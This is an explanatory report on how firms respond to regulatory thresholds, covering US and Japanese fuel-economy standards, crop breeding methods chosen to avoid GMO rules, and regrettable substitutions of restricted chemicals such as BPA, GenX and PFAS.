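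*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) states this more generally. Suppose a rule requires fuel economy of at least σ(a) + κ, where a is an attribute such as size, κ is a constant and σ falls as a rises. If an extra mpg is worth λ to the company, the rule acts as a subsidy of λ on each mpg and a second subsidy of −λσ′(a) on each unit of the attribute. Under a flat standard, σ′(a) is zero, so the second subsidy disappears.

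A sloped standard can still be worth having because it evens out the cost of saving a gallon across cars. Under a flat standard, a large Honda Accord would need a much bigger improvement than a small Volkswagen Jetta, at a higher cost per gallon saved. But if companies can buy and sell credits for exceeding the standard, trading evens out these costs without rewarding larger cars. Ito and Sallee find that a slope is an imperfect substitute for trading.

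Regulators also had a reason to choose footprint over weight, the measure used in Europe, Japan and China. Resources' *Research Questions for the Midterm CAFE Review* explains that a weight-based rule removes the reward for using lighter materials, because a lighter car faces a tighter target. ICCT's *Bad policy ideas that refuse to die* rejects some critics' view that the footprint standard was meant to help Detroit, which makes the largest vehicles.

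Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012), in *Design incentives to increase vehicle size*, simulated how companies might respond to the American footprint standards. In their model, competing car makers could change a vehicle's dimensions, add fuel-saving technology, or give up acceleration for fuel economy. Science & Enterprise reports that they ran 21 scenarios with 473 vehicles, varying how much buyers cared about size, acceleration and fuel costs. Vehicles grew in 20 of the 21. In the simulations, the average vehicle sold in 2014 gained 1 to 16 square feet, and the industry lost 1 to 4 mpg of the improvement it would otherwise have made. The Mackinac Center, a think tank, gives the growth as 2 to 32 percent and notes that the incentive was stronger for light trucks than for cars. In the university release *CAFE standards create profit incentive for larger vehicles* (2011), Skerlos compared the extra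 emissions to those of three to ten coal-fired power plants.

That range is wide because the result depends on buyers' tastes, which the researchers had to assume. Actual growth was near the bottom of the range. The average footprint rose by about 4 percent between 2011 and 2022, according to Resources' *How Much Do Regulations for Fuel Economy and Emissions Incentivize the Production*. Some of that came from buyers switching to larger types of vehicle, so individual models probably grew by less.

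### Japan's weight steps

Japan offers much better evidence, because its fuel economy targets fall in steps as cars get heavier. Under the older of two schedules that Ito and Sallee studied, a car just under 1,520 kg had a target of 13 km per litre, while a car of 1,520 kg had a target of 10.5, which is 19 percent lower. Adding weight without reaching the next threshold left the target unchanged, so a company that added weight to get a lower target had reason to stop exactly at a threshold.

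Ito and Sallee used government data on every version of every new car sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the versions into 10 kg weight bins and measured the bunching at each threshold against a smooth curve. The table shows some of the larger thresholds and excludes Japan's very small kei cars.

| Threshold | Target below and above it (km per litre) | Versions at the threshold, relative to the number expected | Average weight added |
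|---|---|---|---|
| 1,270 kg (old schedule) | 16 and 13 | 2.5 times | 147 kg |
| 1,520 kg (old) | 13 and 10.5 | 3.8 times | 115 kg |
| 2,020 kg (old) | 8.9 and 7.8 | 8.5 times | 121 kg |
| 1,540 kg (new schedule) | 14.4 and 13.2 | 2.7 times | 62 kg |
| 1,660 kg (new) | 13.2 and 12.2 | 4.1 times | 65 kg |

At 1,520 kg, the economists found roughly 390 car versions where they expected about 100. Each cluster was confined to the single weight bin at its threshold, so the companies could evidently control weight very finely. When the government introduced a new schedule with different weight thresholds in 2009, the clusters moved to match. A preference for round numbers, or an engineering reason to build a 1,520 kg car, can't explain this shift.

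Ito and Sallee estimate that the policy made 10 percent of Japanese vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kg. They counted versions of cars rather than sales, so the share of cars on the road could be higher or lower. They also assumed that each extra car at a threshold came from the step just below it, which understates the added weight if some cars jumped two steps. This assumption also helps explain why the new schedule, with its narrower steps, shows smaller weight gains. Two different assumptions about where the extra cars came from gave similar results because the clusters at the thresholds are so large. The estimates compare the policy with a flat standard of similar strictness, not with a market without a rule.

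The added weight works against the purpose of the policy, because heavier cars burn more fuel. It also makes crashes more dangerous for people outside the car. Ito and Sallee estimated the cost of the additional deaths at around $1 billion a year, using earlier estimates of how deaths rise with vehicle weight and the value economists place on preventing a death. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it is less certain than their estimate of the added weight because it also depends on those other estimates.

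The 2009 change also brought a tax incentive for individual models that beat their weight-based target. A company could qualify by improving a model's fuel economy, making it heavier, or both, and its choice showed which was cheaper. Ito and Sallee used these choices to simulate other policies. The weight-based standard did better than a flat standard without credit trading, even after allowing for the distorted weights, but worse than a flat standard with trading.

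### How much of the SUV's rise comes from the rule

The study of Japanese cars can't show how many Americans drive SUVs because of CAFE, since a car that gains 110 kg is still the same kind of car. Light trucks made up about a fifth of new American vehicles in 1975 and nearly half by the early 2000s. Their share fell to about a third in 2009, then rose from about 35 percent in 2011 to 60 percent in 2022, according to Resources. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the recent growth in vehicle size and the shift to trucks had raised average emissions rates by about 10 percent, but that estimate is not evidence of what caused the shift.

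Fuel prices clearly affect the truck share, which fell when petrol became expensive and the economy weakened in the late 2000s, and climbed after petrol became cheap again in 2014 and 2015. The looser standard for trucks was in place throughout. Rising incomes let more households pay for a larger vehicle and its fuel, and many buyers like a high seat and a large boot. SUVs have also grown to roughly half of new car sales in Europe, which has no separate, looser standard for family SUVs, though its targets have depended on vehicle weight.

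The United States has charged a 25 percent tariff on imported light trucks since 1964. The tariff protected Detroit's pickups, and their profits and frames helped the companies build their first large SUVs. It explains less about the later crossovers, because customs officials classed most imported SUVs as passenger cars, which had a 2.5 percent tariff for most of that period. The same SUVs could still count as trucks in their makers' fuel economy averages. The US gas guzzler tax on inefficient cars also exempts SUVs and pickups, so a comparison of cars with trucks would capture the combined effect of that tax and CAFE.

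Neither Whitefoot and Skerlos nor Ito and Sallee assign the rule a share of the SUV's rise. The strongest claim is in a 2025 NHTSA document, which says the separate standards led manufacturers to almost eliminate the station wagon in favour of minivans and crossovers. That fits the incentive, and Subaru's Outback wagon did become a truck under the rules. But NHTSA made the claim while arguing for looser standards, and minivans also hold more people and luggage than wagons. The rule probably influenced the form of the family car more than it influenced how many people wanted a big one.

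### The rules since 2025

In July 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing a CAFE standard to zero. In December NHTSA proposed much weaker standards and a new definition of a light truck. The following September it issued the final rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), in which it writes that "regulatory distortions" had pushed manufacturers into design decisions that didn't match what buyers wanted. The rule took effect on November 30.

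National Law Review gives the standards for model year 2031 before and after the change:

| | Previous standards | New standards |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger cars | 65.8 mpg | 40.2 mpg |
| Light trucks | 45.4 mpg | 26.4 mpg |
| All vehicles | 49.3 mpg | 34.9 mpg |

The gap in fuel burned between cars and light trucks nearly doubles, from about 0.7 to 1.3 gallons per 100 miles. The two figures cover different sets of vehicles, though, because the class definitions will change in model year 2030. Three rows of seats will no longer make a vehicle a truck. To count as a truck for its off-road ability, a vehicle will have to meet all four remaining specifications, since NHTSA dropped axle clearance. A new test will classify vehicles as trucks by how much work they can do, such as hauling. NHTSA expects many crossovers, minivans and SUVs to become passenger cars. The truck standard falls by 14.4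 percent that year to allow for this.

Companies will still have an incentive to raise the suspension or strengthen the frame of a model that narrowly fails the new tests. That incentive is weak while the penalty is zero, but companies plan vehicles years ahead, and a later Congress could restore the penalty. The rule also ends credit trading between companies from model year 2028, which Ito and Sallee found better than the footprint curves. It keeps those curves, which reward size.

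California and a group of states, counties and cities sued in October 2026, and environmental groups sued separately. They argue that the standards fall short of the "maximum feasible" level Congress required. If the new classes survive, researchers will be able to compare crossovers that change class in 2030 with similar ones that don't. But with no penalty in force, researchers could learn little from a lack of response about how companies behave when the threshold costs them money.

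## Crop breeding methods chosen to fall outside genetic engineering rules

Many countries' rules for genetically engineered crops depend on the technique used, so a plant breeder can sometimes avoid them by producing the same trait in a different way. In the United States and the European Union, for example, whether a company needs a regulator's approval for a herbicide-tolerant crop can depend on how it alters the plant's DNA.

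### Three ways to change a plant

Breeders have used mutation breeding to alter crops since the late 1920s. They expose large numbers of seeds or cells to radiation or chemicals, which cause random changes throughout the DNA, and keep the few plants with a useful trait. They have released more than 3,000 varieties this way, including some red grapefruits and malting barleys. Transgenic crops, which reached farms in the 1990s, carry an inserted gene, usually from another species. Gene editing is newer. In the best-known method, CRISPR, researchers give the cell a protein that cuts its DNA at a chosen place, and the cell often makes a small change there as it repairs the cut.

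Mutation breeding and gene editing can produce very similar plants. Imidazolinone herbicides block an enzyme that plants need, and changing a single letter of the enzyme's gene can stop the herbicide from binding. Breeders obtained such changes in wheat, rice and canola by treating seeds or cells with chemicals and keeping the plants that tolerated the herbicide. BASF sells these crops under the name Clearfield. Gene editing can now target the same letter directly. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) does not review mutation-bred crops under its biotechnology rules, which cover only genetic engineering. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* notes the same difference in treatment for herbicide tolerance that arises through spontaneous mutation.

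Mutation breeding can deliver a herbicide-tolerant crop without the cost of approval, but companies didn't necessarily choose it for that reason. They began looking for imidazolinone tolerance in the 1980s, before any transgenic crop was on sale. Buyers' preferences also mattered. Monsanto shelved its transgenic herbicide-tolerant wheat in 2004, largely because export customers didn't want it, while farmers were already planting mutation-bred Clearfield wheat.

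### The plant-pest trigger

In 1987, USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) began requiring authorisation for engineered plants made with a plant pest, because it had authority over plant pests, organisms that damage plants. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) explains that this covered most engineered plants at the time, because the main technique used material from a pest. The pest, *Agrobacterium*, is a soil bacterium that causes tumours by inserting its own DNA into plants. Breeders remove its disease genes and use it to carry the gene they want.

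Duane Morris' *Milk-Protein Soybeans And Fern-Derived Insect Resistance* (2026) gives the example of corn that makes an insect-killing protein from a soil bacterium. Neither the corn nor that bacterium is a plant pest, but the corn falls under the rule if *Agrobacterium*, another soil bacterium, delivered the gene.

A developer can petition APHIS to release a plant from the rule by submitting genetic data, field trial reports and any unfavourable information it knows of. The trade group BIO (2023) estimates that regulation costs $43.2 million for a new transgenic trait and takes up 8.4 of the 16.5 years needed to bring it to market. These industry figures probably include approvals abroad, such as the EU's slow one, so avoiding the American rule would save only part of the money.

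To avoid regulation by the US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), a breeder can take DNA only from organisms that aren't plant pests and deliver it with a gene gun, which fires DNA-coated metal particles into plant cells. The breeder can then ask APHIS to confirm in writing that the plant is not a "regulated article", through a voluntary process called "Am I Regulated?"

Scotts Miracle-Gro, a lawn-care company, sent such a letter in September 2010 about a Kentucky bluegrass that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate. The usual gene for this trait comes from a strain of *Agrobacterium*, but Scotts used one from thale cress, a small weed, along with DNA from rice and corn. In *Regulatory Status of Kentucky Bluegrass Genetically Engineered for Herbicide Tolerance* (2011), APHIS agreed that the rule didn't apply. Scotts could run field trials without permits, even though a different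 engineered grass had escaped from its test plots and established itself in the wild (Pollack, *U.S.D.A. Ruling on Bluegrass Stirs Cries of Lax Regulation*, 2011).

Scotts and Monsanto had also developed a glyphosate-tolerant creeping bentgrass. It went through the full petition process, and APHIS agreed to release it in January 2017, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA will not regulate Scotts’ and Monsanto’s glyphosate-resistant GMO grass* (2017). Both grasses had the same trait and were intended for turf. For the bluegrass, APHIS checked the sources of the DNA and the delivery method, and separately decided not to regulate it as a noxious weed.

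Scotts used the first decision much as device makers use a predicate, citing the bluegrass in letters about St. Augustinegrass in 2012 and tall fescue in 2013. It also described a second bluegrass, into which it delivered DNA "by biolistics", the technical name for using a gene gun. Breeders had long used gene guns on grasses, so this may have been a small change for Scotts, and the main change was the source of the gene.

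### Who used the letters

*Lessons for a SECURE Future* (George, Hornstein and colleagues, 2022) covers 170 of these letters, from 2010 onward, and 131 petitions, from 1991 to 2021.

| | Letters | Petitions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate developers | 66 | 38 |
| Submissions from large companies | 29 | 107 |
| Submissions from companies with under 250 staff | 86 | 21 |
| Species | 62 | 19 |
| Share for grains, fibre and other commodity crops, 2011–2020 | 52% | 87% |
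| Share of traits that were herbicide tolerance, 2011–2020 | 7% | 43% |
| Share of traits that were insect resistance, 2011–2020 | 1% | 22% |

Universities sent another 46 letters but hardly any petitions. APHIS told only five of the 170 applicants that the rule covered their product, so most developers seem to have known before they wrote that theirs fell outside it.

The letters look far more varied, but George and colleagues argue that this is mostly because there were more of them. From 2011 to 2020, each letter added 0.35 new species on average and each petition 0.36. Petitions added slightly more new traits, 0.81 against 0.71. Per-submission averages put the larger group at a disadvantage, though, because repeats become more likely as submissions accumulate. If developers in both groups worked on the same 30 crops, 50 petitions could add at most 0.6 new crops each, and 170 letters at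 most 0.18. There were about three times as many letters as petitions in that decade, so the nearly equal averages for new species suggest that the letters covered a wider range of crops.

The delivery methods are better evidence that the rule affected which techniques developers used. Most petitions involved *Agrobacterium*. Among the letters, most plants with inserted genes were made with the gene gun, while most gene-edited plants were made with *Agrobacterium*. Breeders can use the bacterium to deliver the editing tools, then cross the plant and keep offspring that have the edit but none of the bacterial DNA. The rule doesn't cover those offspring. An inserted gene is harder to separate from the bacterial sequences that arrive with it. So developers in the exempt category avoided *Agrobacterium* mainly where its DNA would have stayed in the plant.

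The letters can't show how many developers switched, because anyone who inserted a gene with *Agrobacterium* would have sent a petition instead. But the pattern is hard to explain by convenience alone. The rules have a similar influence on potato editing. Breeders can't easily remove leftover DNA by crossing potatoes, because growers plant pieces of tuber and crossing loses the variety they want. *Genome Editing for Crop Improvement* describes how researchers can instead put the editing tools into single cells for a short time and grow whole plants from those cells, leaving no foreign DNA.

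In *USDA APHIS Compliance and Inspection Updates*, USDA official Grant (2026) gives yearly counts that add up to 86 letters from 2010 to 2019 and another 86 in 2020 alone. APHIS closed the letter process in June 2020, as it was bringing in a new rule requiring review of some plants the old one had missed. Developers who already had a letter kept their exemption. The rush suggests that developers valued the exemption, though some letters cover hypothetical products, so 86 letters don't mean 86 crops on the way to market.

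### The 2020 exemptions and the court decision

APHIS's 2020 rule, known as SECURE, exempted edited plants that conventional breeding could also have produced. *Divergence and convergence in international regulatory policies regarding genome-edited food* lists the qualifying changes, which include swapping a single DNA letter and inserting a gene already found in the plant's gene pool. APHIS later allowed up to twelve such edits in one plant, each in a different gene, which gave breeders a reason to stay within that limit.

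The rule also exempted a new plant if APHIS had already cleared the same combination of crop, trait and biological mechanism, even if its developer used *Agrobacterium*. Other plants with inserted genes needed a review even if they contained no plant-pest DNA, so a novel grass made like the Scotts bluegrass would no longer have been exempt.

George and colleagues applied these criteria to past submissions. Of the 283 they could analyse, 41 percent would have needed a review and 25 percent would have been exempt. The letters disclosed too little to classify the rest. Even if all of those were exempt, the regulated share would be close to the 43 percent under the old system. But developers had designed these products around the old threshold. Under the new rule, they would have designed for its exemptions, which the simulation can't account for.

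On December 2, 2024, the district court struck down the whole rule after a challenge by farm and environmental groups. It found two main faults. APHIS had said for over a decade that it should consider whether engineered plants could become noxious weeds, then dropped the idea without addressing its earlier concerns. It had also justified the exemption for edited plants by treating the risks of conventional breeding as acceptable. A 2002 National Academy of Sciences study had called that assumption scientifically unjustified, and APHIS hadn't acknowledged the conflict. The court accepted the agency's reasoning for the exemption based on crop, trait and mechanism, but that exemption fell too because APHIS hadn't explained how the judge could strike down only part of the rule. At least 99 plants already exempted kept their status, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA reverts to pre 2020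 regulatory framework for genetically engineered organisms*.

The decision restored the 1987 trigger, which still does not cover most edited plants because they contain no plant-pest DNA. APHIS reopened the letter process within three weeks. By mid-September 2025 it had received 65 letters, 50 of them about edited products, and was replying in 27 days on average, compared with 128 in 2020. The return to the old rules is harder on developers who insert genes with *Agrobacterium*. In November 2026, APHIS opened comments on a petition from Mozza Foods for a soybean that makes cow's milk proteins. The agency has already found, in a draft assessment, that the soybean is unlikely to pose a greater plant-pest risk than an ordinary one.

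USDA may change the threshold again. In May 2026 it asked the public whether its rules should keep separating engineered organisms from conventional ones (*USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation*, The National Law Review, 2026).

### Europe and Canada

The EU's law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) has long exempted mutation breeding. In July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covers only methods with a long safety record, which left gene-edited plants under the full GMO rules. Breeders therefore needed approval to make a single targeted change to a plant's DNA, but not to create many random mutations by established methods.

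On June 17, 2026, the European Parliament voted 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions, to adopt a law that loosens the rules for some plants bred with new genomic techniques (NGTs), according to Food Ingredients First's *European Parliament adopts deregulation rules and rejects seed patent amendments* (2026). Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced will be classed as NGT-1, and regulators will treat them largely like ordinary plants. Plants with more complex changes will stay under the GMO rules. The law will apply two years after it enters into force, which means mid-2028 at the earliest, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*.

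Plants edited for herbicide tolerance or to produce insecticides can't qualify for NGT-1, even if they meet the other criteria, so the threshold depends on the trait as well as the technique. But herbicide-tolerant plants from traditional mutation breeding remain outside the GMO rules, which gives a European seed company that wants this trait a reason to prefer random mutation to editing.

Canada regulates plants with novel traits, whatever technique produced them. A trait is novel if it is new to the species in Canada and could affect the environment. In 1995 Canadian regulators assessed two herbicide-tolerant canolas. Monsanto had made one by inserting a gene, and Pioneer Hi-Bred had made the other by chemical mutation. The table compares how the three systems treat a new herbicide-tolerant crop as of late 2026.

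| Technique | United States (USDA only) | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical mutation | No review | No GMO approval | Review of the trait |
| Gene editing, no foreign DNA left | Usually no review | GMO approval | Review of the trait |
| Inserted gene, no plant-pest DNA | Usually no review | GMO approval | Review of the trait |
| Inserted gene, delivered by *Agrobacterium* | Permits, then a petition | GMO approval | Review of the trait |

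Other American agencies may still apply their own rules on pesticides and food. Under Canada's system, a breeder gains little by switching technique but may gain by choosing a familiar trait over a new one. George and colleagues mention a similar study of developers and traits in Argentina, but their own counts cover only the United States and can't show whether Canadian breeders avoid new traits.

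### Regulation or better technology

Gene editing might have spread just as fast without any exemption, because it is cheap and precise. CRISPR also spread quickly through medical research, where crop rules don't apply. George and colleagues also found that the variety of species and traits in petitions rose from decade to decade, so breeders were widening their range even under the heavier rules. Large companies kept developing transgenic crops, probably in part because editing a plant's own genes can't easily give it an insect-killing protein from a bacterium.

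Precision can't explain why Scotts used a gene gun on its bluegrass, since the gun inserts DNA at random places. The bluegrass was not an isolated case. APHIS slides classify 36 percent of 168 letters from 2011 to 2020, or about 60, as transgenic. Grant's chart shows 53 petitions in the same years, so developers used the exempt route for inserted genes about as often as the regulated one. The plant-pest rule clearly influenced how breeders inserted genes, but its effect on the spread of gene editing is much less certain, because the technology and the exemption became available at about the same time.

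Developers might also have preferred letters because they could keep details secret, even if petitions had been just as quick. More than half of the letters withheld at least one of the gene, the method or the trait, while the petitions were public.

The EU law should allow a better test of whether regulation influences breeders' choice of method. From 2028, an edited drought-tolerant plant could qualify for the more lightly regulated category, but an edited herbicide-tolerant one could not. Editing costs about the same for either trait. If European breeders then edit for drought tolerance but keep using random mutation for herbicide tolerance, while breeders elsewhere edit for both, cost and precision would be poor explanations for the difference.

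## When a restricted substance is replaced by a less-studied one

A chemical company that replaces a restricted substance ends up with a different substance, whereas a plant breeder who switches technique to avoid a rule can end up with nearly the same plant. The new substance is usually a close relative of the old one that few researchers have tested. If it later proves as harmful as the restricted substance, or worse, toxicologists call the change a regrettable substitution.

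### Why companies choose a close relative

When a chemical is restricted, a company can replace it with another, redesign the product, or change the wider system so that the chemical's function is no longer needed. Companies have often preferred direct replacement because the other options tend to be more complex and need more investment, according to *Multiple-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessments of Chemical Alternatives (MCDA-ACA)*. A substitute with a similar structure will usually do the same job on the same equipment, but because of that similarity it may also act on the body in a similar way.

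Regulators know less about a related substance that replaces a restricted one because testing requirements increase with sales. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, a company must register a substance once it makes or imports a tonne a year, and must supply more data as the tonnage grows. Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks* that a substance sold at 1 to 10 tonnes a year may have no data on long-term toxicity or on harm to a developing fetus. If a restriction ends a market of 40 tonnes a year and five related substances take 8 tonnes each, total use stays the same but no company has to run those tests. If sales of one of them later grow to hundreds of tonnes, the tests come after people have been exposed to it for years.

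### From bisphenol A to bisphenols S and F

Manufacturers have used bisphenol A (BPA), which imitates the hormone estrogen, in hard plastics, food packaging and till receipts. As concern grew, many switched to bisphenol S (BPS) and bisphenol F (BPF), sometimes labeling their products "BPA-free".

Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, reviewed the 32 studies of the two substitutes published by June 2014. Only seven used live animals. Seventeen studies had tested a substitute alongside BPA in the same assay, which allows a direct comparison of potency:

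| Substitute | Average estrogenic potency (BPA = 1) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| BPF | 1.07 | 0.10 to 4.83 |
| BPS | 0.32 | 0.01 to 0.90 |

Rochester and Bolden conclude that the substitutes BPS and BPF are as hormonally active as BPA. That fits the average for BPF, but BPS was weaker than BPA in all of these comparisons. The average may miss part of BPS's effect, because two other studies found that it matched or exceeded natural estrogen when it acted on receptors in the cell's outer membrane. In zebrafish, BPS changed hormone levels and reduced egg production, with the first effects at 0.5 micrograms per litre of water. In young rats, it enlarged the uterus at 20 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, far more than people normally take in.

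People take in the substitutes for BPA. One study of urine from 100 American adults found BPS in 78 percent of samples and BPF in 55 percent, compared with 95 percent for BPA.

Regulation only partly caused the switch from BPA to BPS and BPF. The EU did not adopt its ban on BPA in food packaging and other food-contact materials until December 2024, long after the substitutes had become common. Rochester and Bolden attribute the switch mainly to consumer concern. The "BPA-free" label still worked much like a regulatory threshold, since a product qualified by leaving out one named substance.

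### From long-chain PFAS to GenX

PFAS are a group of more than 10,000 synthetic chemicals that resist water, grease and heat and break down extremely slowly. The two best-studied, PFOA and PFOS, have long carbon chains and stay in the human body for years. Under an agreement with the Environmental Protection Agency, the main American producers phased out PFOA by 2015. DuPont, which had used PFOA to make non-stick coatings, replaced it with a shorter-chain relative, HFPO-DA, known as GenX.

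The EPA reviewed GenX before production began, and in 2009 it let DuPont make the chemical under an order that required some testing and limits on emissions. GenX also had the advantage of leaving the body in days. But in 2021 the EPA set the reference dose for GenX, the daily amount it considers safe over a lifetime, at 3 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. The figure for PFOA was then 20, so GenX looked nearly seven times as toxic as the chemical it had replaced. In 2024 the agency cut the PFOA figure to 0.03, which made PFOA look a hundred times as toxic as GenX. Because the new PFOA figure rests on studies of people and the GenX figure on liver damage in mice, nobody can say with much confidence how the two compare.

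In April 2024 the EPA limited GenX in drinking water to 10 parts per trillion, and PFOA and PFOS to 4 each. In May 2026 it proposed to rescind the limits for GenX and three related substances or mixtures (EPA, 2026). The limits for PFOA and PFOS would stay, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *EPA Announces Rulemaking to Rescind SDWA Drinking Water Limits for Certain PFAS*. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (2026) explains that the EPA now reads the law as requiring public comment first on whether to regulate a substance and later on the limit, whereas the 2024 rule had only one round. NRDC (2026), an environmental group, says that reading is wrong and the proposal is illegal. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a final rule. If the EPA adopts the proposal, federal law will limit PFOA in tap water but not GenX, which replaced it.

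### From brominated flame retardants to organophosphates

Flame retardants have gone through two rounds of replacement. Manufacturers phased out polybrominated biphenyls in 1976 and replaced them with the very similar polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs), according to *Organophosphorus Flame Retardants*. PBDEs then built up in the environment and in people, including in breast milk. The European Commission and California acted against them in 2004. American producers discontinued two of the three commercial mixtures by 2005 and promised to discontinue the third by 2013.

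Organophosphates took over much of the market. Europe used about 90,000 tonnes of phosphorus-based flame retardants in 2015, twice the amount of brominated ones. Organophosphates leave the body faster than PBDEs, but *Toxicity Assessment of Organophosphate Flame Retardants Using New Approach Methodologies* warns that their wide use may mean greater exposure. California listed one common replacement, TDCIPP, as a carcinogen in 2011. Weis (2016) writes in *The Value of Alternatives Assessment* that many substitutes for certain brominated retardants "may be as concerning" as the originals.

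Restrictions on PBDEs did not remove the demand for flame retardants. California had applied a flammability standard to furniture since the 1970s, and manufacturers met it by adding flame retardants to the foam. After the state banned one PBDE mixture, they switched to other flame retardants. *Identifying Chemical Groups for Biomonitoring* records that California revised the standard in 2014 so that furniture could pass without flame retardants. Unlike a ban on a single chemical, the revision removed the reason to look for a substitute.

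### Flavoured vapes

The American restriction on flavoured e-cigarettes had a similar gap, but the replacement was a different device rather than a new chemical. From February 6, 2020, the FDA prioritised enforcement against prefilled cartridges in flavours other than tobacco and menthol, which teenagers were using in large numbers, but it left out flavoured disposables.

Shops stopped selling mint and fruit cartridges, and sales of disposables in those flavours rose. According to *e-Cigarette Tobacco Flavors, Public Health, and Toxicity*, disposables rose from 29.9 percent of units sold in February 2020 to 49.6 percent in July 2022. *E-cigarette Unit Sales by Product and Flavor Type, and Top-Selling Brands* reports that total monthly sales were 7.2 million units, or 46.6 percent, higher in December 2022 than in January 2020, which implies growth from about 15.5 million to 22.7 million. Together,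 the two sources indicate that cartridge sales stayed at roughly 11 million units a month, so nearly all of the growth came from disposables.

The restriction on flavoured cartridges probably didn't cause all of the shift to disposable e-cigarettes. An earlier count shows disposables already rising before the restriction, from 10.3 percent of sales in August 2019 to 19.8 percent in May 2020, though its shares are lower than the later count's and the two can't be combined. *Youth Use of e-Cigarette Flavor and Device Combinations and Brands* gives more direct evidence, from a national sample of young people surveyed in 2019 and 2021. Those who had used sweet-flavoured cartridges were no more likely to quit than other users, and 84 percent of those who kept vaping had changed their flavour, their device or both. Use of Juul cartridges also fell in England and Canada, which had no such rule,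 so some of the switching reflects fashion.

Some e-cigarette makers then changed the nicotine. The FDA's authority covered products made or derived from tobacco, so in 2021 the disposable brand Puff Bar returned to the market with nicotine it described as synthetic. Congress closed this gap in March 2022 by extending the law to nicotine from any source. Total e-cigarette sales fell from May to December of that year, but state flavour bans, inflation and larger, longer-lasting devices may also explain the drop. By 2023 some vapes contained 6-methyl nicotine, a close relative of nicotine that the new wording doesn't clearly cover. Synthetic nicotine is the same molecule as tobacco nicotine, with the same known risks, but 6-methyl nicotine has had very little safety testing.

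### How often substitutes turn out worse

These cases can't show how often substitution fails, because researchers chose them after it had failed. The literature on "regrettable substitution" rarely covers successful swaps, such as titanium dioxide for lead in house paint. Some swaps are hard to classify as successes or failures, such as the ozone treaty's replacement refrigerants, several of which spared the ozone layer but trapped heat. Nobody seems to have taken a full list of restricted chemicals and recorded what happened after each restriction. A survey by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), reported in European Rubber Journal's *ECHA* (2020), asked companies why they had replaced hazardous chemicals, but the answers don't show whether the replacements were safer. Thin data have the opposite effect and lead to undercounted failures, because a harmful substitute looks safe until somebody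 tests it.

The nearest thing to a count covers one family of chemicals. Srebny, Henneberger and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Estrogenicity*, tested BPA and 26 alternatives in six types of cell assay. They took 25 of the alternatives from the priority list of a European research partnership, so they did not select them for having gone wrong. Sorting their results by how strongly each substance activated the estrogen receptor gives:

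| Potency compared with BPA | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| Higher (1.9 to 26 times) | 5 |
| From a tenth of BPA's up to nearly equal | 9 |
| Less than a tenth | 5 |
| No effect at doses that left the cells healthy | 7 |

On this measure, 21 of the 26 were less potent than BPA, including BPS (about a quarter as potent) and BPF (a little over a third). But six of the seven with no estrogenic effect activated PPARγ, a receptor linked to weight gain that BPA did not activate. The seventh broke down in the test liquid. The most benign alternative, TMCD, is structurally quite unlike a bisphenol. A company that chose a substitute only because it was not estrogenic would therefore often have chosen one with a different hazard.

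Cell tests rank the hazards of substitutes only roughly. Some of the chemical binds to proteins in the test liquid and never reaches the cells, and Henneberger, Bardehly and colleagues (2026) warn in *In Vitro Exposure Assessment Improves Hazard Ranking of Bisphenol A Alternatives* that ignoring this can put the substances in the wrong order. The ranking also depends on which harm is considered. *Bisphenol S in Food Causes Hormonal and Obesogenic Effects*, a review of diet studies, rates bisphenol S (BPS) as probably worse than bisphenol A (BPA) for the reproductive system, about equal for metabolism, and milder for DNA damage and immunity.

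Direct evidence of harm to people is less common, but the solvent 1-bromopropane is a clear case. Companies adopted it in the late 1990s to replace solvents that they knew or suspected caused cancer, and *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks* reports that cases of severe nerve damage appeared among workers within months. Most bisphenol substitutions seem to have modestly reduced one hazard, with unknown effects on others. The failure rate of chemical substitutions in general is unknown.

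### Restricting a whole class

If companies keep replacing restricted substances with close chemical relatives, regulators can restrict the whole family at once. For example, a ban on every bisphenol would remove BPS, BPF and the five alternatives that were more potent than BPA. It would also remove tetramethyl bisphenol F, which chemists developed for can linings because it doesn't act like estrogen, although it does activate PPARγ. The alternatives Pergafast and BTUM would stay on the market because they aren't bisphenols, even though both activated PPARγ strongly.

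The largest attempt so far is the EU's proposal on PFAS, which Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden submitted in January 2023. It covers almost any substance with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom of a specified kind, more than 10,000 in all, but excludes a few groups that break down completely. One purpose, according to Mondaq's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026), is to stop companies from substituting one PFAS for another. The definition still excludes molecules whose fluorinated carbons each carry a hydrogen atom.

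ECHA's risk committee estimates that a comprehensive restriction could cut PFAS emissions by about 96 percent over 30 years. ECHA's economic committee, which adopted its final opinion on November 19, 2026, supports a ban with exemptions for uses where the cost of a ban to society would exceed the benefit. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026), the committee couldn't specify every exemption, partly because it lacked data. It didn't assess eight sectors in detail, including military uses, printing and seals, and recommends temporarily exempting all of them.

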